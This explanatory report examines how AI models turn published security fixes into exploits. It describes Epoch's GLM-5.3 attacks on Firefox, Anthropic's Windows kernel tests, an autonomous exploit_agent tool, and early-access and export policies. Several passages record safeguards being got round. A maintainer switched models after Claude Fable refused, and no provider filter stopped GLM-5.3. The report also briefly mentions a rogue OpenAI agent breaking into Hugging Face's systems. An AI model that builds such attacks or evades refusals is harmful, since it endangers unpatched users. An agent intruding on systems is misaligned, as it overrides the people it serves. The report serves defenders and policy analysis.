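The bottleneck therefore seems unlikely to be permanent, but it will probably outlast the current head start. At the later end of Anthropic's estimate, attackers would get matching models by early June 2027. To clear the existing backlog by then, maintainers would have to patch flaws more than six times as fast as they did between May and November, even if no new reports arrived. They are much more likely to fix the dangerous flaws in time if they can tell which ones those are, which is harder when a model rates every flaw as critical.

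## Do fixes reach users before attackers can use them?

Many users get fixes only after attackers can use them. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI showed that an AI model anyone can download could turn Mozilla's published fixes into working attacks on Firefox before Mozilla had shipped those fixes to users. So when defenders use a head start to fix hundreds of flaws, the published fixes also help attackers find those flaws. This can leave people who update late less safe than before, at least for a while.

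### Why a fix reveals the flaw

A security fix is usually a small change to a large program, so an attacker can locate the flaw by comparing the old and new versions. The attacker still has to work out how to trigger the flaw and then build an exploit, which used to take weeks of work by scarce experts. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 disclosed flaws took a month or more to exploit.

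In open-source software, developers often put a fix in the public code days or weeks before they release it. Until the release, even diligent users have no update to install. After that, how much longer the patch gap lasts depends on how quickly each user updates.

Rapid hardening produces far more of these clues. Mozilla alone made 423 security fixes in April 2026. One round of Chrome and Firefox updates in late September fixed over 100 flaws (Arghire, 2026, *Chrome, Firefox Updates Patch Over 100 Vulnerabilities*).

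Whether a published fix makes a user safer depends on how quickly they install it and how soon attackers would have found the flaw themselves. As an invented example, suppose attackers have a 20% chance of discovering a hidden flaw within a year, on average halfway through it. Without a fix, a user can expect about 36 days of exposure that year. If defenders publish a fix and attackers use it to build an exploit almost immediately, a user who updates within 36 days is better off, but one who takes 90 days is worse off. With an 80% chance of discovery, the break-even point is about 146 days. Over several years the fix looks better, because without it the flaw would have stayed in the program. A device that never gets the fix is less safe, because publication helps attackers exploit a flaw it still has.

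Early access is valuable while attackers can't yet find the flaws themselves, but that is also when they learn the most from published fixes. Exploiting a flaw is easier once someone has pointed it out, so attackers may not need a model as good as the defenders'.

### An open model against Firefox

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. It was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, but it was about six to seven months behind the best closed models, Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

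The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), they gave the model a version of Firefox, a few simple tools, and all the information that was public on the day that version came out. This included fixes that Mozilla had added to its public code but not yet shipped. Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements, without giving details of the flaw.

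The researchers told GLM-5.3 to look for fixes missing from the current release, then left it to work alone. It had to recognize which changes were security fixes, choose which flaws to use, and build an attack from them. To succeed, it had to produce a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. A criminal could use such a page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

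GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. It had up to 48 hours for each attempt, and its fastest success took about 12 hours. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) put the computing cost at about $1,000 per version. They had first spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including early tests and a realistic offline environment. A real attacker would also have to pay for some preparation, but could then attack each new release for about $1,000.

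Flaws revealed by published fixes weren't enough to attack the most recent versions of Firefox, because the browser's other protections still kept the model from reading the file. The model therefore combined one of these flaws with an unpublished one, which it found by itself in every attempt. Epoch reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27. The fix should make similar attacks harder, but it is unclear whether they would still work.

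The attacks on those versions were therefore partly zero-day attacks, and hiding the fixes would have removed only one piece of them. The model's consistency is also worrying, because other people running GLM-5.3 could probably have found the same unpublished flaw.

No provider's safeguards stopped the work, including Z.ai's. The researchers had called the task a security exercise, but otherwise they behaved as a real attacker would. Someone who runs the model on their own machines wouldn't face a provider's safeguards.

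The same approach failed against Chrome after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They also make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall. Still, Firefox updates itself and its developers respond quickly, so many other programs probably have a longer patch gap.

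### Secret code helps only a little

Microsoft keeps the source code of Windows secret, but it has to send customers the finished program. Attackers can compare the versions from before and after a fix, using tools that turn the program back into rough code without the original names and structure. This work is specialized and slower than reading source code, and for a long time that difficulty gave customers some protection.

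Xiao and colleagues tested whether AI models could use a released fix to attack a machine that hadn't installed it. They chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel that Microsoft had fixed in January and February 2026. For each flaw, they gave a model the versions from before and after the fix, a rough reconstruction of the old code, and Microsoft's short public notice. The model then had to attack a machine running the old version.

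Mythos Preview crashed the machine through 18 of the flaws, all within six hours. It turned eight into full exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Claude Opus 4.8, a public model that Anthropic tested with its safeguards off, produced 15 crashes and no full exploits. So in June the hardest part of the work, building full exploits, still required a restricted model. Epoch hasn't tested whether open-weight models can build them for closed software.

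These exploits help only someone who can already run programs on the machine, so an attacker would need another way in first. The attacker would also have to find targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection without help from these exploits.

The Windows test did undermine one method that organizations use to decide which updates can wait. Microsoft rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, based on what human researchers could do, and it had put 14 of the 21 flaws in its two lowest categories. Mythos Preview triggered crashes through 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one rated "Exploitation Unlikely".

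Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic had also tested 18 published fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs inside web pages. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the flaws in about 12 hours. It finished the first in just under an hour, 18 days before the release containing the fix. The researchers tested the engine outside the browser, so the model didn't have to get past Firefox's sandbox, which made the task easier than Epoch's. They also removed the developers' test for the flaw from each fix, so withholding those tests, as some projects do, isn't enough to hide how a flaw works.

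### When a hint is enough

Attackers may not need a finished fix. Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, reported an account given in August by Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language. Developers had shared a security patch for discussion, and would normally take a few days to agree on it and release it within a week or two. Madhavapeddy's website was receiving attempted attacks within about ten minutes.

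Madhavapeddy then found that his own AI agents could find the flaw from only a rough idea of it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes him as concluding that he could have exploited it "well before the public patch was available". When Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

This is the experience of one maintainer, who already knew which flaw his agents were supposed to find. An attacker with the same hint would have to tell the real flaw from false alarms. But the result is plausible because a hint greatly reduces the amount of code to search, and even small models spotted the FreeBSD flaw once Fort had isolated the right code.

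By November, somebody had automated the process of turning security patches into exploits. Google's Threat Intelligence Group found an exposed server running a tool called exploit_agent, which uses several AI models, some of them locally. The tool continually compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement. When it identifies a likely flaw, it writes and launches an exploit without waiting for a person. Riley (2026) notes in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that Google had seen no fully autonomous attacks of this kind two months earlier.

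The server also held data stolen from victims, but it may have been stolen with the ordinary hacking scripts on the same server rather than by exploit_agent. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. A note in the settings, written in Russian, called the project a "pilot".

Google's analysts think attackers may find it more efficient to use AI models on published fixes than to look for zero-days. The speed of recent exploits supports this view. In late August, attackers used two flaws in PaperCut's print management software as zero-days. After the flaws became public, security researchers used AI models to build working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, another group of attackers began a campaign that reached hundreds of organizations. The security company GreyNoise believes this group used AI to write its exploits.

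However, many AI-written exploits are useless. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google complaining about a flood of "LLM-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't". These waste defenders' time too, because they have to check whether the threat is real.

### Who updates late?

How long the gap lasts after a release depends largely on where the software runs. The figures below for Firefox, Windows and business software come from Xiao and colleagues, and KIberblick reports Epoch's estimate for phones and routers.

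| Where the software runs | What delays the fix | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox on personal computers | Waiting for a release, then for the user to restart the browser | Median of 19 days from public fix to release in early 2026, before Mozilla moved to roughly weekly updates |
| Office computers on Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's managed update service | Gradual rollout, then a restart | 7 days to reach 90% of devices, with a forced restart on day 11 |
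| Business software in general | Testing, approval and scheduling | Many weeks or months |
| Phones and home routers | Manufacturers have to prepare their own updates | Often weeks or months |
| Factories, utilities, hospitals and embedded devices | Fixed maintenance periods, uptime guarantees and manufacturers' control | Months to years, or never |

Autopatch is probably one of the faster ways to update a company's computers. Even so, Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any of those computers received the update.

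Industrial equipment takes longer to update, for reasons that better software can't easily remove. A power plant or factory may run continuously and shut down for maintenance only on fixed dates. An update that makes a controller malfunction can stop production or injure someone, so engineers want to test it first on identical equipment, but few operators have a spare set.

Hospitals have a similar problem with scanners, infusion pumps and other medical devices. Often only the manufacturer can change the software, and it has to check that the device still works safely before releasing an update. The hospital then has to take the device out of use to install the update.

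Cameras, routers and other cheap connected devices may have no automatic updates, and their owners may not know that a fix exists. Some manufacturers stop supporting a product while people are still using it, or go out of business. After that, a newly discovered flaw can remain for as long as the device is plugged in.

In 2017, WannaCry, a worm that locked people's files and demanded payment, showed how much damage slow updating can do. It struck 59 days after Microsoft released the fix and hit many organizations, including hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. The attackers used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and hackers had leaked, so they didn't have to work one out from the fix. WannaCry is therefore better evidence of how slowly organizations update than of how quickly attackers used to turn fixes into exploits. AI could now give attackers an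 exploit just as early without a leak.

### Ways to shorten the gap, and their costs

More frequent releases are the simplest remedy. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Suppose fixes enter the public code at random times, ship in the next release, and take an attacker two days to exploit. A four-week schedule gives attackers an average of about 12 days with a working exploit before anyone can install the fix. Weekly releases reduce this to just under two days, or about three days if the attacker needs only 12 hours to write the exploit.

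Some fixes wait longer than one release because developers first try them in a test version. Ament and colleagues recommend moving fixes through that stage faster. This would leave less time to notice mistakes, and it would mean more restarts for users and more work for companies that test every update themselves.

Developers can also keep a fix private until they are ready to ship it. This would have hidden the clues GLM-5.3 used against fully updated browsers, but it doesn't help people who update late, since attackers can study the release itself. Privacy also makes it harder for outsiders to review a fix or help write it, so curl's overloaded maintainers moved toward handling fixes more openly in October. Keeping fixes private is much easier for a project with paid staff than for one that relies on volunteers.

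Epoch's researchers suggest that developers stagger the release of fixes for flaws that could be combined in one attack. This would give an attacker fewer flaws to combine, but it would also leave some open longer, which is dangerous if attackers are likely to find them independently.

An embargo gives companies that use a shared component time to prepare their own updates before a flaw becomes public. But each additional person who knows about the flaw could let slip a hint, and Willison reports that Madhavapeddy thinks current open-source embargo practices look incompatible with flaws being found so quickly. A shorter embargo reduces the risk of a hint getting out but gives these companies less time to prepare, so their customers may have to wait for a fix after the flaw is public.

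Rushing an announcement can also leave users without information they need. In August, Willison quoted a comment on the forum Hacker News by the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying tool. The maintainer wrote that the wait for a CVE number, the standard identifier for a published flaw, had grown from two or three days to three or four weeks. He was releasing fixes marked "CVE-PENDING", which makes it harder for organizations that track flaws by number to tell which fixes to install.

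Automatic updates remove the delay caused by users ignoring notices. They also spread mistakes quickly, as happened with CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024. The usual precaution is to update a few machines first and continue if nothing breaks, but each day of checking leaves the other machines exposed. It is therefore worth rolling out a fix for a known, easily exploited flaw faster than a fix for a flaw that may not matter.

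A string of outages in November 2026 raised the question of whether organizations were patching too hastily. Between November 11 and 17, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the outages. The US director of national intelligence attributed one of the outages, the NSA's, to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

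That one case is a reason to keep testing updates, but hardly one to go back to slow patching. It also shows why a longer head start would help, since organizations could install fixes in a planned order instead of all at once. They had little chance to do so during October's run of serious flaws. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that response teams were strained.

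Owners of systems that can't be updated in time can put a filter in front of them that recognizes and blocks the attack. Security engineers call this virtual patching, and a commenter on Schneier's post lists it among Madhavapeddy's proposals. A web company can add such a filter for all its customers in one place. But the flaw remains, and an attacker may find a variation the filter misses or reach the system from inside the network. A hospital with an old scanner may have to disconnect it from the network, even if doctors then have to carry its images to another computer by hand.

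## Who gets early access, and who is left unprotected?

Large American technology and finance companies got access first, and most of them had the staff to use it. Small utilities, rural hospitals and organizations outside the United States generally got it later, if at all. Many of the smallest organizations would gain little from a model alone, because they have nobody to act on what it finds. Access has also depended on politics, as the US government's order of June 12 showed.

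### Reach or consequence?

A developer that can admit only a few hundred organizations has two sensible ways to choose them. It can favour companies whose products protect many others, such as cloud providers and firms that run security for their clients, or operators of systems whose failure would do the most harm, such as power and water. Ee and Kraprayoon discuss both approaches.

A browser maker and a water utility would rank in opposite orders under the two aims. A fix to a popular browser can protect hundreds of millions of people, but most of them would lose nothing worse than passwords or money in an attack. A water utility may serve a single town, but the town has no other supply. Ee and Kraprayoon also want planners to consider recovery time. A power grid with good fail-safes may be running again in hours, while a damaged water plant could take days.

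The browser maker and the utility also need different kinds of help. The browser maker owns its code and employs people who can change it, so it can use a flaw-finding model immediately. The utility mostly runs equipment that other companies built. If a model finds a flaw in a pump controller, the manufacturer has to write the fix. The utility has to know that it owns that controller, keep it off the open internet, and install the fix when it arrives. So an AI developer that cares about the consequences of an attack should often give the model to the utility's suppliers and help the utility in other ways.

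Anthropic's June expansion of Project Glasswing combined the two aims. It added sectors such as power and water, but most of the organizations it added were ones where an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Hardly any utility serves that many. American Water, one of the largest in the United States, serves about 14 million. But many of the new members were vendors, whose fixes can also reach small towns.

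Suppliers of operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, had already complained about being left out of the first round. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) quotes an unnamed source as saying that the people who chose the first members "weren't thinking in those terms". Hackers backed by Iran had recently disrupted operational technology in several US industries, targeting equipment made by Rockwell Automation. In October, Rockwell became a founding partner in a later Anthropic program.

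Some products rank highly on both lists. Ee and Kraprayoon cite the security firm Mandiant's finding that the four most exploited vulnerabilities of 2024 were all in edge devices, which sit where a network meets the internet. A hospital, a port and a bank may all rely on the same model of device, so its maker is a strong candidate for early access.

### From a model to a working defence

Ee and Kraprayoon compare early access to a Covid-19 lockdown, which buys time but does lasting good only if people use the time. China kept the virus out for two years, but too few of its elderly were vaccinated, and many died when the restrictions ended. Ee and Kraprayoon propose a three-stage equivalent of Operation Warp Speed, the US government's crash program for Covid vaccines.

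First, the government would rank defenders by how badly they need help. "Critical infrastructure" is too broad a category for this, since the official US definition includes shopping malls. Among civilian systems, Ee and Kraprayoon would prioritize energy, water, transport and communications, along with the software and devices that many sectors share.

Next, developers, security companies and operators would turn the models into tools that a water plant or hospital can use. National laboratories could provide digital twins, simulations detailed enough for engineers to test a tool without endangering the real plant. ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on a similar effort to find and patch software flaws in hospitals. Governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, because security companies otherwise have little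 reason to build for customers who are few, poor and all slightly different.

Finally, teams of engineers would visit the operators and help install the tools. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest publicly funding these teams, and perhaps creating a national service program to train more people.

Ee and Kraprayoon's diagnosis is convincing, but much of their plan would take longer than the head start. They say training skilled staff could take years. Ranking defenders and sending out engineers who are already trained could help during the head start. New tools and newly trained staff would probably be ready only for later models.

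### Why small operators gain little from access

More than 97% of the 156,000 public water systems in the United States serve fewer than 10,000 customers each, according to the Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*. The institute, a nonprofit, offered water utilities a free coach each and free training in basics such as passwords, software updates and recognizing fraudulent emails. Of the 113 utilities that expressed interest, 72 started the course and 43 finished.

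The course was supposed to take about six weeks, but most participants needed much longer. Of 57 survey respondents, 26 cited a lack of security staff as a reason they might not act on the training, and 24 cited a lack of money. Some participants were their utility's only employee.

The course is a useful test of whether small utilities have time for free help, although it didn't involve AI. Two in five utilities that started this basic course didn't finish it, and those that volunteer are probably keener than average. Few of the utilities that didn't volunteer could supervise a model that reports hundreds of possible flaws. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, told Nextgov/FCW that organizations need to think about what happens once they have access: "where do they start?"

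Hospitals and ports have similar difficulties. A hospital needs people who can check a new tool's work and introduce it without interrupting care, and it often can't change the software in its medical devices. Port authorities run old, complicated systems and compete with banks for the same security experts. The military may also need ports to move and supply its forces.

Being an unimportant target also protects small operators less than it used to. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's sewer systems are surprisingly vulnerable to cyber attacks* argues that AI agents are well suited to repetitive attacks on many targets that are each too small to be worth a person's time. Hackers have already breached more than 100 American water utilities, as Greig (2026) reports in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*.

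### Programs that send people as well as models

In a June 2 executive order, President Trump told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models "where appropriate". Cybersecurity Dive called this a major test for a diminished agency. CISA had cut funding for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps local governments and utilities respond to attacks.

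Several programs for these defenders followed between late August and late October:

| Program | Who it is for | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Project Watershed 250 (White House and Texas, August) | Texas water utilities | Free security and AI tools in a six-month pilot |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders (OpenAI, September) | Essential services worldwide | Subsidized models, training and technical support |
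| Critical Infrastructure Defense Program (Anthropic, October) | Companies that secure utilities and other infrastructure | Models, onsite engineers and threat research |
| Community Cyber Resilience Foundation (Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute, October) | Up to 500 small US utilities | $10 million in tools, installation help and training |
| Project Lifeline 250 (White House, October) | South Carolina hospitals | Free security assistance |

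These programs are closer to what Ee and Kraprayoon asked for than Glasswing was in April. OpenAI is running a pilot with the information-sharing center whose funding CISA had cut. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* reports that participants get hands-on help checking and ranking findings and coordinating repairs, but that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many defenders are in the first group. Anthropic's new program works through companies that utilities already employ, so a utility doesn't need its own AI expert.

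The scale is still small. $10 million divided equally among 500 utilities is $20,000 each, which might pay to install some equipment but wouldn't pay for a permanent employee. Even if all 500 were water utilities, they would be about one in 300 of the country's water systems.

Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, found it unclear who would pay for the models in Anthropic's program, or how its partners would test fixes without disrupting utilities. eSecurity Planet's *Project Watershed 250* raises a similar doubt about whether small utilities can maintain their fixes once the outside experts leave. The announcements mostly report dollars and places, but a count of the exposed controllers the programs have repaired or taken off the internet would be more useful.

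### Requests from abroad

Most of Glasswing's first members were large American companies, and foreign banks and governments soon asked to join. By late April, several US banks had access. Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) also reported that Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, had called for wider access. For European banks outside the program, the delay mattered most for code they had written for themselves.

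European Union officials also pressed for access and scheduled a session on Mythos in the European Parliament for May 6. Anthropic declined to attend because of the short notice, according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*.

The White House wanted slower expansion and opposed a plan to increase the number of organizations with access from about 50 to 120, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. An unnamed official cited the risk of misuse and Anthropic's limited computing power. Anthropic's June expansion went beyond that plan, after several weeks of work with the US government and others. The Bridge Chronicle's *India Gets Access to Anthropic's Mythos Model, Amid Rising Cybersecurity Demand* cites a Financial Times list of countries that included India, Japan, South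 Korea, Canada and much of western Europe.

Trump's executive order, also from June 2, proposed a voluntary system for later models. Under the terms in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers could let the government use a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and work with the government to choose those partners. The order expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

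### The order of June 12

Ten days later, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Department used export-control law to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide, including to foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

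Reuters obtained the letter and reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models. The risk was serious if, as officials believed, someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

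The order's legal basis was also in doubt. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Anthropic's customers use its models remotely. One of them, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes their complaint that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

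The government eased the order in two steps. On June 26, a second letter from Lutnick let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On June 30, the department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had restored Mythos 5 only for a set of US organizations and was still working with the government on access for the other Glasswing members, including those abroad. Vetted European defenders were therefore still waiting for the unfiltered model after the filtered one had become available to anyone in Europe.

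The approved US institutions lost two weeks of access to Mythos 5, a modest part of a head start measured in months. The longer-term problem is that defenders abroad now know that Washington can cut off a tool they depend on. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes frustration among European officials and other allies. It also describes US officials' concern that one partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too closely linked to China. That concern is a reason for the government to be involved, since an AI company can check a member's security practices, but an intelligence agency probably knows more about such links.

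OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners on June 26, at the government's request, and it told the government who they were.

### Is it fair to choose?

Restricted access gives the chosen companies an advantage over their competitors and makes a developer's claims hard to check. The June order added government secrecy to these problems. Soon after it took effect, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) criticized private directives for leaving industry and the public uninformed about the threat. Independent researchers also lose a way to prepare for attacks. In Axios's *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, one researcher said he uses frontier models to understand how attacks are changing, and worried that restrictions would make future attacks harder to anticipate.

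Outside testing can reduce the secrecy without a public release. The AI Security Institute's published tests of Mythos Preview gave people outside Glasswing some independent evidence. But such tests don't help a small company that wants to search its own code for vulnerabilities.

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source programmers and smaller security teams too, rather than controlled by a few providers of closed models, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. A team that downloads an open-weight model doesn't need a company's approval to use it, and no government order can switch off its copy. Hugging Face said it had used Z.ai's previous model to defend itself when a rogue OpenAI agent broke into its systems.

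Z.ai was also promoting its own product. It let selected partners use GLM-5.3 first, planned to release it publicly about two weeks later, and said it would reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users. Critics replied that such limits are hard to enforce once people can download and alter a model.

Open release also favours whoever can act fastest. A criminal can start using a downloaded model the same day, while a utility with one employee may not start for months, if ever. Restricted access gives that utility a better chance, but only if the chosen defenders fix the products it uses and someone helps it install the fixes.

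## How soon do openly available models catch up?

Open-weight models have recently matched the hacking ability of the best closed models about four to seven months after those models came out. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, the gap was just under five months if the Chinese model GLM-5.3 counts as a match, and about seven months if it doesn't. Testers disagree about whether it counts.

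### How to measure a lag

To measure the lag, testers give an open-weight model a set of hacking tasks, find the earliest closed model that scored about the same, and subtract the closed model's release date from the open-weight model's. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. On short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out 4.3 months earlier, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*.

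The estimated lag can differ by months depending on the test. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's own scores for GLM-5.3, which put it slightly ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on CyberGym, by 84.5% to 83.8%. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 about two months earlier, which suggests a lag of about two months. But GLM-5.3 hadn't caught up on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It scored 54.4%, and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. CyberGym also doesn't separate the best models well, because several of them score between 82% and 86%.

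Test results also depend on how hard testers try to get the best performance from a model. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models because it didn't adapt its set-up to them. A cap on tokens can also make a model look weaker than it is if it needs more tokens than other models to solve the same problem.

A model's performance also depends on the software around it, called a harness. ExploitBench's hardest milestone is arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run any code the attacker chooses. In early results that Anthropic describes, only one model besides Mythos Preview reached it, and only with a proprietary harness. Official test results also differ slightly, with GLM-5.2 scoring 21.4% on ExploitBench in one government assessment in July and 24% in another.

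Finally, the measured lag depends on the start and end dates chosen. Glasswing's first partners had Mythos Preview for several weeks before April 7, while the public got a model of that class only on June 9, behind filters. GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August, more than five months after the partners' first use but less than three months after the public release. The end date is just as uncertain, since Chinese developers often offer a model as an online service a week or two before publishing its weights. Defenders' head start should be measured from when they get access, usually until the weights come out, because anyone can then remove the safeguards.

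### Four months or seven?

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, is the most careful published measurement. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application or breaking a weak cipher. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both about four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

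Only eight of the 70 tasks were at the hardest level, which normally requires at least ten years' experience. The four-month figure therefore comes mostly from easier tasks, but Mythos Preview's main advantage was in the hardest work.

AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, and found a longer lag. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of the 32 steps, then stalled, and got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and wasn't among the strongest hacking models even when new.

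AISI gives these results less weight because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a stalled model lacked a particular hacking skill or had lost track of a long task. A better harness might fix the second problem without changing the model, and seven months would then be too long an estimate.

AISI used both kinds of test to estimate its published lag of 4 to 7 months. It had earlier estimated a lag of 6 to 10 months from internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

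The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs would help if V4-Pro's failures were partly due to chance, but not if it can't do a necessary step at all. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

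AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got much the same result from different tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model level with Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, and had the filters around the American models switched off so that blocked requests wouldn't lower their scores. It combined the results using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model on a single scale.

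But the combined score didn't show how far GLM-5.2 trailed in writing exploits. In ExploitBench, a model gets a flawed version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for milestones on the way to arbitrary code execution. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

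The gap was much smaller for finding flaws. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found GLM-5.2 about as good at this as leading American models. So in early summer, attackers with a free model were close behind defenders at finding flaws but far behind at exploiting them.

### What Kimi K3's zero means

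Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. In the meantime, the British and American institutes tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but significantly below the best American models. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, compared with an average of 20 for the American models.

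Kimi K3's score of zero against 20 may represent a gap of only a few months, rather than years. In the early results that Anthropic describes, Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model did so even once without the proprietary harness. So almost every model in the spring scored zero, as Kimi K3 did. Kimi K3 was still behind the best model of April, which was a little over three months older, so it lagged by at least that long, but its score doesn't show how much longer.

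Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, completing an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finishing the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3's average falls between those of Opus 4.6 from February (16 steps) and the first version of Mythos Preview from April (22), which implies a lag of roughly three to five months.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also found that Kimi K3 improved on GLM-5.2. In its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 was more reliable over long sessions and recovered better from failed approaches. But it had no verified successes on Irregular's hardest set of tasks, where it found promising leads without turning them into proven attacks.

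The assessments measure the weakness in exploit-writing better than they explain it. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have relied on distillation from American models, whose filters block answers that involve writing exploits. If so, a developer that trained directly on exploit-writing could close the gap quickly.

### Did GLM-5.3 match Mythos Preview?

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which had practised finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments during training, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company released the weights after a two-week delay for safety testing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3.

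GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score two months earlier. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found the new model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

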